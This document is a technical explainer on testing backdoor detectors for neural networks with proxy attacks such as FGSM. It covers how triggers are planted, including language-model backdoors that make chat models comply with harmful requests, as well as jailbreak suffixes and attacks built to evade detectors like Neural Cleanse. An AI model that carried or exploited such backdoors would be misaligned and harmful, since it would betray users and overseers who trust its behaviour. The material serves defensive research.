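# Proxy attacks such as FGSM in the evaluation of backdoor detectors

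## What is a backdoor detector, and what is FGSM?

A backdoor is behaviour that someone has planted in a machine-learning model and that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, such as a patch of pixels or a phrase. An ordinary input to which the attacker has added the trigger is called a triggered input. A backdoor detector is a program that looks for signs of such tampering. Its user does not know the trigger in the model under test, so the people who build and assess detectors often substitute a known attack for it, called a proxy attack. One candidate is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which comes from research on a different weakness of neural networks and does not require a backdoor.

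### How an attacker plants a backdoor

The best-known method for planting a backdoor comes from *BadNets* (2017), in which Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg used MNIST, a collection of small greyscale images of handwritten digits. They copied a share of the training images, added a bright pixel or a small bright pattern to the bottom right corner of each copy, and changed its label to the target class, the output an attacker wants for triggered inputs. Then they trained a standard network on the original and altered images together. Training adjusts a network's weights towards features that predict the labels, and on the altered copies the bright corner predicts the label perfectly. The network therefore learns to classify digits and also to output the target class when the corner contains the bright pixel or pattern.

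Gu and colleagues ran 90 versions of the single-pixel attack, one for every pair of an original digit and a different target digit. In every version, the network gave the attacker's label on at least 99.91% of triggered images. The same method worked on photographs of traffic signs. When the researchers stuck a yellow Post-it note on a real stop sign, the tampered network labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

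An ordinary accuracy test misses the backdoor. A buyer who has outsourced the training will usually hold back some correctly labelled images and accept the model if it does well enough on them. These images don't contain the trigger, so they don't activate the backdoor, and adding more of them would not help. On clean digits, the error of the tampered networks was at most 0.17 percentage points above that of an honestly trained one, and in some cases slightly below it. The buyer's position is not unusual. *Countering Backdoor Attacks in Image Recognition* (Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues, 2024) cites an industry survey in which 48.1% of participants used weights from third parties.

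The usual measure of how well a backdoor works is its attack success rate, the share of triggered inputs on which the model gives the attacker's output. In *STRIP*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2019) reached 99.86% on MNIST after poisoning only 600 of 50,000 training digits. The backdoored network classified 98.86% of clean digits correctly, compared with 98.62% for the clean network, so a buyer testing both on clean digits would have found the backdoored one slightly more accurate.

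### Judging an input, judging a model

An input-level detector checks whether a single input carries a trigger. Gao and colleagues' STRIP is a simple example that runs while the model is in use. It blends the incoming image separately with each of, say, 100 clean images that the user has set aside, and feeds all the blends to the model. Blending obscures a clean digit, so the model may classify an 8 blended with a 3 as a 3, an 8 or something else, and it spreads its probability over several classes. A strong trigger survives the blending, and the model still predicts the target class with near certainty. STRIP measures the spread by averaging the entropy of the predicted probabilities over the blends, and flags the image if the average is too low.

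A model-level detector judges whether a whole model contains a backdoor, and it needs no suspicious input to do so. The standard example is the method of Wang, Yao and colleagues, in *Neural Cleanse*. For each class in turn, it searches for the smallest patch that would send images of every other class there. A mask m sets how far the patch overwrites each pixel and a pattern Δ sets the colours, so the altered image is (1 − m)·x + m·Δ. Gradient descent then looks for the m and Δ that minimise

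ℓ(yₜ, f((1 − m)·x + m·Δ)) + λ·|m|

where f is the model, ℓ is the classification loss for the candidate class yₜ, |m| is the size of the mask, and λ is a weight that the method adjusts so that over 99% of clean images still switch class. In an honest model, turning every digit into a 7 takes a large alteration. In a model with a backdoor to class 7, it takes no more than the attacker's own trigger.

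Neural Cleanse therefore compares the patch sizes across classes. It takes each size's distance from the median and divides it by 1.4826 times the median of all such distances to get an "anomaly index". A class with an unusually small patch and an index above 2 counts as a likely target class. On MNIST, where Wang and colleagues had planted a sixteen-pixel trigger, the search recovered a patch of size 12 in the same corner. *Poison-then-Hide* (2026), which introduces a backdoor attack on pretrained image encoders, still runs a version of this method as one of its tests.

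### Scores, thresholds and error rates

Both detectors produce a score and compare it with a threshold. The true positive rate is the share of attacked inputs (or models) that the detector flags, and the false positive rate is the share of clean ones that it flags by mistake. Moving the threshold trades one against the other. Gao and colleagues tested 2,000 clean and 2,000 triggered digits, with a small square as the trigger, and reported error rates at three thresholds. In counts, their rates come to the following:

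| Entropy threshold | Clean digits flagged | Triggered digits flagged | Triggered digits missed | False positive rate | True positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.026 | 20 of 2,000 | 1,963 of 2,000 | 37 | 1% | 98.15% |
| 0.046 | 40 of 2,000 | 1,978 of 2,000 | 22 | 2% | 98.9% |
| 0.058 | 60 of 2,000 | 1,985 of 2,000 | 15 | 3% | 99.25% |

The false positive rates here are nominal. The researchers fitted a normal distribution to the entropies of clean inputs and read off the threshold below which 1%, 2% or 3% of them should fall. A user can do this without ever seeing a triggered input. The true positive rate is another matter, and to measure it Gao and colleagues had to play the attacker and use a trigger of their own. (Their abstract puts the overall share of missed inputs below 1% at a false positive rate of 1%. The square on MNIST, at 1.85%, is an exception.)

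For an input-level detector, the true positive rate is the share of triggered inputs that the detector flags. It is easily confused with the attack success rate, which is the share of triggered inputs on which the backdoor works. An attack can succeed on 99% of triggered inputs whether the detector flags all of them or none.

A model-level detector is scored on whole models, so large samples are hard to collect. Wang and colleagues found an anomaly index above 3 in all six backdoored models they examined, and below 2 in every matching clean model. That is a true positive rate of 100%, but a single miss would have lowered it to 83%. Counting by class also reveals false positives. In a face-recognition model with 1,283 classes, the method flagged the real target class and 23 classes that were not targets.

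Because each pair of rates belongs to one threshold, researchers often report the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) as well. This is the probability that a random attacked case scores higher than a random clean one, with ties counting half; 1 is perfect separation and 0.5 is chance. Suppose two attacked inputs score 0.9 and 0.4 and two clean inputs score 0.5 and 0.1. Of the four possible pairs, the attacked input scores higher in three, so the AUROC is 0.75. (For STRIP, where low entropy is the suspicious sign, one reverses the scale first.)

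*Stealthy Backdoors as Compression Artifacts* (2021) uses AUROC to evaluate Neural Cleanse because any particular cut-off for the anomaly index would be "somewhat arbitrary". Against the paper's own attacks, Neural Cleanse had an AUROC above 0.7 in 7 of 36 settings but failed to identify the actual target class. A detector can thus rank backdoored models above clean ones without finding the backdoor.

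### FGSM, worked by hand

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered at test time to cause an error, without any tampering with the model. FGSM is one of the cheapest ways to make one. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, defined it by a single formula, which in slightly simplified notation is

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(x, y))

Here x is the input, y its correct label and L the model's loss, a number that grows as the prediction gets worse. The gradient ∇ₓ L gives, for each feature of the input (each pixel, in an image), the direction and rate at which the loss changes as that feature increases. FGSM uses only the gradient's sign, so it moves every feature by the same small amount ε, up or down, whichever raises the loss.

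Suppose a logistic classifier has two features, a and b, and computes the score s = 2a − b. It gives label 1 a probability of 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ) and predicts label 1 whenever the score is positive. For the input (0.3, 0.2), whose true label is 1, the score is 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4. Label 1 therefore gets a probability of about 0.60, and the prediction is correct.

With the usual logarithmic loss, the gradient at this point is about (−0.80, +0.40), so the loss rises if a falls or b grows. The gradient's signs are (−1, +1), so with ε = 0.2, a drops to 0.1 and b rises to 0.4. The new score is 0.2 − 0.4 = −0.2. Label 1 now has a probability of about 0.45, so the prediction flips.

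The score fell by 0.6, which is ε times the sum of the absolute weights, 0.2 × (2 + 1). The direction of the changes matters, because if both features had gone up by 0.2, the score would have risen to 0.6 and the classifier would have become more confident.

The same sum explains why images are so vulnerable. With n features and an average absolute weight of m, the score of a linear model can shift by ε·m·n. A thousand features with an average weight of 1 allow a shift of 10 even when ε is only 0.01. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that neural networks behave linearly enough for the same to be true of them, and their results fit the argument. With pixel values between 0 and 1 and ε = 0.25, FGSM caused error rates on MNIST digits of 99.9% for a simple softmax classifier and 89.4% for a more elaborate maxout network. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) notes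 that a larger ε makes the attack succeed more often but also makes the changes to the image easier to see.

### Many small steps, and a chosen destination

For a logistic classifier, FGSM finds the most damaging change that the limit ε allows. In a deep network the loss surface curves, and the gradient at the starting point may be a poor guide to what lies a full step away. Projected gradient descent (PGD) deals with this by taking many small steps and computing the gradient again after each. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote it as

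xᵗ⁺¹ = Π(xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(xᵗ, y)))

where α is the step size and Π, the projection, pulls any feature that has strayed more than ε from its original value back to the limit. In the example above, steps of 0.05 would lead from (0.3, 0.2) through (0.25, 0.25) to (0.1, 0.4) after four rounds, and the projection would cancel every later step. PGD gains nothing there, since the model is linear.

PGD gains a lot on real networks. Mądry and colleagues started it from 100,000 random points around each of several test images and found that the final losses clustered closely, with no extreme outliers. They conjectured that no other attack using only gradients would do significantly better. This remains unproven, but researchers have adopted PGD widely enough that *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) describes it as the standard benchmark attack for adversarial defences.

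In the form given here, both attacks are untargeted. They push the input away from its correct label, and any wrong answer counts as success. A targeted attack aims at one particular wrong answer. The attacker puts the desired label into the loss in place of the correct one and steps the other way, x′ = x − ε · sign(∇ₓ L(x, y_target)), which lowers the loss for that label and so, as *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) explains, raises its probability. With two classes the distinction vanishes. With a thousand it matters, because untargeted FGSM can scatter its victims over many classes, whereas most backdoors send every triggered input to one. (Most, since Gu and colleagues also built a traffic-sign backdoor whose only aim was a wrong answer.)

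### How the two attacks differ by construction

FGSM computes a new perturbation for each input to a trained model, whereas a backdoor attacker typically chooses the trigger before training, and the model learns it during training. Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues (2020), in *Dataset Security for Machine Learning*, similarly classify backdoors as attacks on both training and testing, and adversarial examples as attacks on testing alone. FGSM also changes nearly every pixel slightly, while the square trigger in the STRIP experiments completely overwrites nine pixels, or 1.15% of the image. These differences don't settle whether an adversarial example can activate a backdoor already in the model, which has to be tested experimentally.

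Wang and colleagues overstate the contrast when they write that an adversarial modification is ineffective on other images. Earlier work, which Gu and colleagues cite, had already found universal perturbations, single patterns that fool a network on many different images.

Exceptions have also become common among backdoor attacks. Five of the nine that Dunnett and colleagues classify use triggers that vary with the input. In *Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor Attack*, Nguyen and Tran (2020) trained a second network to generate a separate trigger for each image. They also trained the classifier on correctly labelled images carrying triggers made for other images, so that it would learn to ignore mismatched triggers. On three image datasets, the attack success rate was above 99%, and the classifier correctly classified 88% to 97% of images with mismatched triggers. Neural Cleanse did not flag these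 models because no single small patch works on all inputs.

Nguyen and Tran say that such triggers are hard to tell from adversarial noise. Unlike FGSM perturbations, however, these triggers come from training the classifier and the generator together, before any user receives the model.

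## Why test a detector with an attack other than the real one?

If a user had run Neural Cleanse on one of Nguyen and Tran's backdoored models, it would have reported no backdoor, just as for a clean model, and the user couldn't have told from the output that it had missed one. Clean data are enough to estimate the false positive rate, but estimating the true positive rate requires triggered inputs, which a user who doesn't know the trigger can't make.

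A low false positive rate also doesn't indicate the true positive rate. A useless detector that gives every input a random score between 0 and 1 and flags scores above 0.95 has a respectable false positive rate of 5%, but it also catches only 5% of triggered inputs. Clean data alone can't distinguish it from a detector that has the same false positive rate and catches every triggered input. The AUROC can't be calculated without attacked inputs either.

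Evaluators therefore use a proxy attack to set the detector's threshold, choose a layer or another setting, report a detection rate, or rank several detectors. The requirements for a good proxy are very different for each of these uses, and the threshold can often be set without one.

### Thresholds from clean data

Yi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Probe Before You Talk*, set the threshold of their language-model detector, BEAT, from clean inputs, as Gao and colleagues did with STRIP. When a prompt contains the trigger, the backdoors they study make a chat model comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. BEAT uses one harmful request that the model reliably refuses as a probe. It appends each incoming prompt to the probe, samples ten short replies, and measures how much they differ from ten replies to the probe alone. An ordinary prompt hardly affects the refusals, but a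 prompt with the trigger tends to end them, which makes the difference large.

Yi and colleagues set their threshold at the 95th percentile of scores from about 100 clean prompts. On other clean prompts, the false positive rate was between 5% and 8% across two models and two datasets. The excess over 5% is unsurprising, because with 100 prompts to set the threshold and another 100 to check it, sampling error alone has a standard deviation of about three percentage points.

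In the same experiment, BEAT had a true positive rate of 99% to 100%, but only against known triggers. The study's triggers range from the word "SUDO" to a passage of Shakespeare. Someone who deploys BEAT can check the false positive rate on their own prompts but has to trust the reported true positive rate.

*BDetCLIP* (Niu, He and colleagues, 2024) uses an even simpler rule. Its detector protects CLIP, a model that matches images with text. It scores an image by comparing its similarity to accurate descriptions of each class with its similarity to class names followed by an irrelevant sentence. Changing the text affects similarity less for images that contain the trigger, so the detector flags any image that scores below the lowest score in a small set of clean images.

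Suppose that set has n images and the next clean image comes from the same source. Each of the n + 1 images is equally likely to have the lowest score, so the expected false positive rate is 1/(n + 1), or 1% with 99 images and 0.1% with 999. However, more clean images can only lower the threshold, which may let more triggered images through, and the clean images don't show how many. Niu and colleagues mention that one could instead base the threshold on recall (the true positive rate), but that would require triggered images.

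*Differential Analysis of Triggers and Benign Features for Black-Box DNN Backdoor Detection* (2023) sets the threshold h standard deviations below the mean clean score, and the user adjusts h on a second clean set until the false positive rate is acceptable. All three rules fix one error rate and leave the other uncontrolled. An evaluator would need a proxy whose scores fall in the same range as the real trigger's to find the threshold that best balances the two. How much this matters varies. According to *BaDExpert* (2023), the right threshold for its detector may differ from one attacked model to the next. Yet on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs, a single fixed threshold kept the attack success rate below 20% for every attack in the comparison and reduced clean accuracy by no more than 5%.

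A user may also have no clean data, only a training set that may be poisoned, which is the case Pal, Yao and colleagues (2024) consider in *Backdoor Secrets Unveiled*. In this case, many earlier methods for finding the poisoned images need a threshold set by hand or knowledge of the share of images that the attacker altered.

For a model-level detector, each clean case is a whole model, and a buyer usually has only the suspect model. A call for proposals from IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, allowed detectors to learn from example classifiers labelled as clean or backdoored. *Detection of Backdoors in Trained Classifiers Without Access to the Training Set* (2019) calls such labelled examples "unrealistic in practice".

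### What the other jobs demand

An evaluator can use a proxy to choose a detector's settings even if it gives a poor estimate of the detection rate, as long as the same setting works best on both the proxy and the real trigger. Suppose a detector can read either of two layers of a network. On the proxy it catches 80% of attacked inputs at layer A and 60% at layer B, and on the real trigger it would catch 40% and 30%. The proxy rates are twice the real ones, but the evaluator still correctly chooses layer A.

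The same change to a detector can affect its performance on two attacks differently. Niu and colleagues raised the length limit on the irrelevant sentences in their detector from 10 words to 30. The AUROC for a patch trigger fell only from 0.987 to 0.980, but for a pattern blended into the whole image it fell from 0.887 to 0.644. An evaluator who tuned the detector on the patch trigger would have seen almost no reason to keep the sentences short.

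*CSO-LLM* (2026), which describes a detector for language models, uses a proxy in this way, choosing a layer and a penalty weight with the help of a backdoor planted in copies of the suspect model. *CEPA* (2024) does without one. Its detector runs at several layers and relies on the layer with the smallest p-value. (That calls for some care with the threshold, since the smallest of several p-values will often be small by chance.)

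Reporting a detection rate is far more demanding, because the proxy and the real trigger must push the same share of inputs past the threshold. Yi and colleagues compared BEAT with three older approaches, and their results show how much depends on the trigger. ONION deletes the words of a prompt one at a time and looks for a word whose removal makes the rest much more fluent. Deletion also removes words, but looks for a change in the tested model's reply. Paraphrase translates the prompt into German and back and again compares replies. With the false positive rate held at 5%, they caught the following shares of triggered prompts:

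| Trigger | ONION | Deletion | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| A string of digits and punctuation | 100% | 0% | 61% |
| SpyL4bb | 97% | 44% | 22% |
| CalatheaOrnata | 70% | 4% | 0% |
| ILoveAppleJuice | 36% | 49% | 43% |
| GlobalWarmingIsReal! | 9% | 2% | 31% |

ONION judges fluency with GPT-2, a small separate language model, and never consults the model under test. The spread in its column therefore comes from the wording of the triggers. An evaluator who tested ONION with the string of digits would report a perfect score, and a user facing the last trigger in the table would catch one prompt in eleven. (BEAT caught every triggered prompt in all five cases.)

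A detector's results depend on how the evaluator plants the backdoor as well as on the trigger. *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models* (2024) points out that researchers usually pick training settings that produce an effective backdoor with little compute. These settings may change the model more than the attack requires, and so make the backdoor easier to detect.

A proxy can inflate or deflate every rate and still be useful for ranking detectors, as long as their order stays the same. In the table, the order changes with the trigger. ONION is the best of the three detectors against the top three triggers, Deletion is best against the fourth, and Paraphrase is best against the last. Niu and colleagues had a similar result with images when they compared BDetCLIP with TeCo, which corrupts an image in various ways and checks how consistent the model's answers remain.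 With "ant" as the target class, BDetCLIP had the higher AUROC on the patch trigger (0.990 against 0.934), but TeCo had the higher one on the blended pattern (0.974 against 0.943). The order also reversed for "banana", though not for "basketball". Averaging over several attacks hides these reversals, and the average depends on which attacks the researchers included.

### Defining an attack by description

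A defender can also prepare for an unknown trigger by working from a general description of the attack instead of examples. *DeBackdoor* (Popovic, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2025) calls this deduction, as opposed to induction, in which a program learns from a collection of triggered inputs or backdoored models. The paper considers a developer who has one third-party model and a few clean images, and who can run the model but not inspect it. This developer has no examples of the attack but has a rough idea of what a trigger might be, such as a patch somewhere on the image that makes the model assign almost every image to one class. A program can search for a patch that fits this description.

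The description leaves the location, size and pattern of the patch open. DeBackdoor starts with a random patch, changes it slightly, and tries it on the clean images. The natural measure of progress is the attack success rate, but a small improvement to the patch may not flip any image's label, in which case the rate stays the same. Popovic and colleagues therefore use a continuous version:

cASR = the average over the clean images of 1 / (1 + e^(−λδ))

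where δ is the model's probability for the candidate target class minus its highest probability for any other class. When λ is very large, each term is close to 0 or 1 and the result is the ordinary attack success rate. With a moderate λ, the measure rises as δ does, even before a label flips. The search keeps every improvement and sometimes accepts a worse patch, less and less often as it goes on, to avoid getting stuck. If it finds a trigger with a cASR above 95%, the developer treats the model as backdoored.

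That cut-off comes from the definition of a backdoor, since most attackers want a success rate of at least 95%, so setting it doesn't require an example attack. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026) argues that any perturbation that activates the backdoor is enough for detection, so the search doesn't have to find the attacker's own trigger.

Still, DeBackdoor assumes that the defender knows the generic types of trigger (patches, blended patterns, filters, warping). For WaNet, an attack that slightly warps the image, Popovic and colleagues searched over the grid sizes in the original WaNet paper. A developer facing an unknown attack would not know those sizes.

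The 95% cut-off can also fail. LIRA is an attack that learns a faint noise pattern. On traffic-sign models in which LIRA gave each class its own wrong label, the search reached an average cASR of only 59.3%, compared with 10.2% on clean models. With that average, more than a third of the backdoored models must lie below 95%, and a developer who kept to that cut-off would accept them. The AUROC was 1.00, so a lower cut-off would have separated the two groups, but a developer with a single model has no way of finding it. All of DeBackdoor's published detection rates come from eight known attacks.

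Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, describe normal behaviour instead of the attack. Their method makes many small random changes to the model's weights and records the loss on a new input and on a set of trusted inputs. If the model handles the new input as it handles the trusted ones, the losses should rise and fall together, so a weak correlation marks the new input as anomalous. The method needs no triggered inputs, but they still evaluated it mainly on known backdoors. These backdoors are themselves stand-ins for models that reason abnormally or deceptively, which they ultimately want to catch but which researchers can't reliably obtain in natural settings.

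An evaluator may occasionally be able to recover the real trigger and test with it instead of a proxy. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026) reports that backdoored language models tend to memorise the data used to poison them, and that simple prompting can often extract complete examples, including the trigger.

### Has anyone used FGSM as a stand-in trigger?

FGSM would be a convenient proxy because it works on the model under test, whereas planting a backdoor means retraining. Researchers have tuned detectors on FGSM examples in the related field of out-of-distribution detection (detecting inputs unlike the training data). For backdoor detectors, a short search found no paper that tunes or tests on FGSM or PGD examples in place of triggered inputs. Some may exist, but the search gives no basis for calling the practice standard.

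Adversarial attacks also have other roles in backdoor research. *Attack To Defend* (2024) uses them to detect poisoned models, so they are part of the detector, not a substitute for the trigger. Yi and colleagues tested BEAT on jailbreak suffixes to show that it had a second use. These suffixes are optimised strings that make a model comply with a harmful request without a planted backdoor. BEAT caught 84.7% of prompts with a suffix designed to work on many requests, but only 54.7% when the suffix was optimised separately for each request, as FGSM computes a separate perturbation for each image. This test used a different model, so the figures aren't directly comparable with the 99% to 100% for triggers.

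*A Unified Framework for Analyzing and Detecting Malicious Examples of DNN Models* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) is the closest case. It adapts four methods for detecting adversarial examples to triggered inputs, on the grounds that both kinds of input carry a small perturbation that forces a wrong answer and both look anomalous while the model processes them.

One of the four makes many randomly altered copies of the model and counts how many change their prediction for a given input. An adversarial example usually lies just across the decision boundary, so small alterations to the model change its label more often than a clean input's. A triggered input tends to lie far from the boundary, because one fixed trigger has to work on every image. Its label stays the same even when the alterations are large enough to make the copies misclassify most clean images. Jin and colleagues therefore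 had to reverse the test for triggered inputs, using larger alterations and flagging the inputs whose labels did not change. The original test, tuned on FGSM examples, would have flagged inputs whose labels changed easily and missed the triggered ones.

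## How well has FGSM served as a proxy in out-of-distribution detection?

A typical out-of-distribution input is a photograph of a house number shown to a network trained only on animals and vehicles. As with a hidden trigger, the user doesn't know in advance what the detector will have to catch, but researchers have plenty of unfamiliar images to test it on. They can tune a detector on FGSM examples, test it on house numbers or street scenes, and measure how much detection performance is lost by tuning on the substitute. These results are the best available evidence on FGSM as a stand-in for an unknown anomaly, although they concern unfamiliar inputs rather than triggers.

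### Fitting a detector to FGSM examples

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, built their detector on the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a point lies from the centre of a cloud of points, relative to the cloud's spread in that direction. From the training images they compute the mean μ_c of a layer's features for each class c, and one covariance matrix Σ for all classes together. A new image x then gets the score

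M(x) = max over c of −(f(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μ_c)

where f(x) is the image's features at that layer. The score is close to zero if the image lies near some class and strongly negative if it lies far from all of them.

So far the method needs only ordinary training images. The detector then combines the layer scores in a weighted sum, Σ α_ℓ M_ℓ(x), because some layers separate familiar from unfamiliar images much better than others. Lee and colleagues fit the weights α_ℓ by logistic regression, which needs examples of both kinds of image.

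If the researchers have no outliers for the second group, they create substitutes by perturbing ordinary images with FGSM. They compute the layer scores of the originals and the perturbed copies, and fit the weights that best separate the two. Then they fix the weights and test the detector on real outlier datasets that they did not use in the fitting.

(The detector also takes an FGSM-style step on every incoming image, in the direction that raises M, because this helps to separate the two groups. That step has a size of its own, which has nothing to do with the ε of the proxy.)

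Detection depends heavily on the tuned parts. Lee and colleagues trained a ResNet, a common type of image network, on CIFAR-10 and used SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, as the outliers. At a false positive rate of 5%, the detector caught 54.5% of the house numbers using the last layer alone, and 96.4% with the other layers and the extra step added.

Lee and colleagues claimed in *A Simple Unified Framework* (2018) that their method keeps its performance when tuned without outliers. One NIPS reviewer thought the whole evaluation should have assumed unknown outliers, since with known ones the task is a "toy problem" of separating two classes, but noted that performance fell only a little under the stricter condition. Another reviewer asked which images and which model the adversarial examples came from.

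### What the substitution cost

Gomes, Alberge and colleagues (2022), in *IGEOOD*, tuned the Mahalanobis detector both ways, on FGSM examples and on real outliers, while comparing it with their own detector. For the tuning on real outliers, they used 1,000 images from the test dataset and tested on the rest, so FGSM was compared with nearly ideal tuning data. The table gives the share of outliers caught at a false positive rate of 5%, averaged over several outlier datasets. (Papers in this field usually count familiar images as the positives, so they call this share the true negative rate.) The last two columns describe the FGSM examples.

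| Network and training data | Caught, tuned on real outliers | Caught, tuned on FGSM | Mean size of FGSM perturbation | Network's accuracy on FGSM examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet, CIFAR-10 | 76.6% | 75.9% | 0.21 | 19.5% |
| DenseNet, CIFAR-100 | 67.2% | 60.4% | 0.20 | 4.45% |
| DenseNet, SVHN | 93.3% | 93.7% | 0.32 | 54.7% |
| ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 82.5% | 78.6% | 0.21 | 23.7% |
| ResNet, CIFAR-100 | 70.4% | 57.4% | 0.20 | 12.49% |
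| ResNet, SVHN | 96.8% | 96.3% | 0.25 | 50.0% |

On average across the six networks, the detector caught 81.1% of outliers when tuned on real outliers and 77.0% when tuned on FGSM examples. This drop of about four points is modest, but it varied between networks. The two trained on CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photographs in a hundred classes, lost 7 and 13 points. Of the other four, one gained slightly and the rest lost at most 4 points.

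The results also varied widely between outlier datasets. For the ResNet trained on CIFAR-100, the standard deviation across these datasets was 36 points with FGSM tuning and 30 with tuning on real outliers, so the average is a poor predictor of performance on any single kind of outlier.

Gomes and colleagues' own detector caught 92.9% of out-of-distribution inputs with real outliers and 79.5% with FGSM. The version with real outliers also uses their mean and spread as an additional term in the score, so the gap does not measure the effect of the proxy alone.

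FGSM tuning also transfers to other adversarial attacks. Lee and colleagues reported that a detector tuned on FGSM could catch the more complex BIM, DeepFool and CW attacks, and *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?* (2020) found the same for a variant of the detector that ignores class labels. This is weaker evidence that FGSM is a good proxy, since all four attacks perturb an image to mislead the same network.

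### Choosing ε

Saying that a detector was "tuned on FGSM" does not fully describe the procedure unless the perturbation size, ε, is also given. In Gomes and colleagues' experiments, FGSM reduced the DenseNet's accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 77.6% to 4.45%, so nearly all the proxy examples were images that the network got wrong. On SVHN the perturbation was larger, yet the network still classified 54.7% of the examples correctly. The two sets of examples are therefore very different proxies, although both were made with FGSM. In describing how they made the examples, Gomes and colleagues list the perturbation sizes but give no rule for choosing them.

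Erdil, Chaitanya and colleagues (2020), in *Task-agnostic Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Kernel Density Estimation*, did have a rule. Their detector estimates, for each channel of the network, how common a given activation is among training images. It combines the channel scores by logistic regression, again with FGSM examples as the outliers, and it uses more FGSM examples to decide how much to smooth each estimate. For ε they tried 0.01, 0.1, 1, 2 and 5 and kept the value that performed best on held-out adversarial images. (On a pixel scale from 0 to 1, a step of 1 could turn black into white, so these values presumably belong to another scale and can't be compared directly with those in other papers.)

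They also tuned the competing detectors on FGSM and published the results for every ε. Here are the shares of outliers caught at a false positive rate of 5% by their own detector, the Mahalanobis detector and an energy-based one, all used with a network trained on CIFAR-10. TinyImageNet is a collection of small photographs from 200 classes.

| Detector and outliers | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.1 | ε = 1 | ε = 2 | ε = 5 |
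|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel density, SVHN | 82% | 88% | 94% | 93% | 96% |
| Kernel density, TinyImageNet | 68% | 83% | 92% | 90% | 81% |
| Mahalanobis, SVHN | 56% | 74% | 92% | 96% | 95% |
| Mahalanobis, TinyImageNet | 88% | 90% | 81% | 84% | 88% |
| Energy-based, SVHN | 100% | 96% | 93% | 22% | 42% |
| Energy-based, TinyImageNet | 24% | 38% | 64% | 70% | 63% |

The paper's main comparison reports results for ε = 1. This was a good choice for the kernel density detector, and the best of the five values on TinyImageNet. But it was the worst of the five for the Mahalanobis detector on TinyImageNet, LSUN and iSUN (the last two are datasets of scenes). Testing on held-out FGSM examples could not have revealed this, because it only measures how well the detector catches more FGSM examples.

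The energy-based detector was by far the most sensitive to ε. Its tuning retrains the network on the proxy, so it can learn much more of what is peculiar to FGSM. At ε = 0.01 it caught practically every house number but missed 99.75% of the Gaussian noise images, which most people would consider the easiest outliers to detect. At ε = 2 it caught all the noise images but only 22% of the house numbers.

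The ranking of the detectors also depends on ε. On TinyImageNet, the Mahalanobis detector leads at ε = 0.01, 0.1 and 5, and the kernel density detector leads at ε = 1 and 2.

Erdil and colleagues also examined why FGSM tuning works well. They ran their detector on one channel at a time and plotted the AUROC for FGSM examples and for four outlier datasets. With CIFAR-10 as the training data, the curves had a similar shape, low in the early channels and higher in the later ones. Since the weights depend on which channels are informative, this similarity would explain why weights fitted to FGSM examples also suit real outliers. With CIFAR-100, most but not all of the outlier datasets showed the same similarity.

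The same method did less well on brain scans. FGSM can use any kind of label, so Erdil and colleagues applied it to a network that divides a scan into anatomical regions. After training on scans from one site, the detector caught between 56% and 60% of scans from other sources, depending on the dataset. It still beat the five alternatives they tried. They did not also tune it on real outliers, so it is unclear how many of the misses were due to FGSM.

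### Tuning without outliers, revisited in 2026

In *Tuning Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detectors Without Given OOD Data*, Mondal, Xie and colleagues (2026) compared FGSM with two other sources of substitute outliers. They present tuning on adversarial examples as an idea from outside the field, although Lee and colleagues had used it in 2018. They argue that it should work because an adversarial perturbation moves an image into a region where training images are rare.

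Their own method makes outliers from the training data. It picks M classes at random, trains a new copy of the network without them, and treats their images as unfamiliar, which for that copy they are. It repeats this N times with different classes, draws S tuning sets from each split, and looks for the detector settings φ that minimise the average loss

ℓ(φ | M) = (1/NS) · Σᵢ Σⱼ L(φ; fᵢ, Dᵢⱼ)

where fᵢ is the i-th retrained network, Dᵢⱼ is its j-th tuning set of familiar and held-out images, and L is low when the detector separates the two well (they used the AUROC). The method compares several values of M on freshly drawn tuning sets, keeps the best, and applies the resulting settings to the original network. This takes a lot of training. For CIFAR-10, with one to five classes left out and ten random draws of each, it means 50 extra networks.

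The FGSM baseline perturbs ordinary images with an ε of 0.005, 0.01 or 0.1. The other baseline uses images of pure Gaussian noise at three noise levels. Mondal and colleagues complain that papers using such proxies tend to set these values by hand, even though the results vary considerably with them and a user has no real outliers to guide the choice. They therefore tune a detector at each level and choose between levels by checking the detector on new examples of the same proxy, much as they choose M. This makes the comparison fairer, but it has the same weakness as Erdil and colleagues' rule and seems to favour whichever ε produces the most easily detected examples.

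The experiments covered five detectors that work on a network's internal activations. ReAct caps large activations, ASH removes all but the largest, and KNN measures the distance to the K-th nearest training image, so each has one setting to tune. VRA and PLF reshape the activations in more complex ways and have three and seven settings, respectively. The networks were trained on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, and two versions of the larger ImageNet photograph collection, with 200 and 1,000 classes. Each network was tested on five or six outlier datasets, for 135 comparisons in all.

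Held-out classes gave the best AUROC in 71 of the 135 comparisons in the tables, FGSM in 34 and Gaussian noise in 27, and those two tied in the other three. For the detectors with one setting, FGSM did nearly as well as held-out classes, winning 28 comparisons to 32. For VRA and PLF it won only 6 of 54, against 39 for held-out classes. (According to the text, held-out classes won all five comparisons for PLF on the ResNet trained on 1,000 classes, but in the table they won three.) Many of the wins are tiny. For KNN on CIFAR-10, the AUROCs from the three ways of tuning never differ by more than 0.001.

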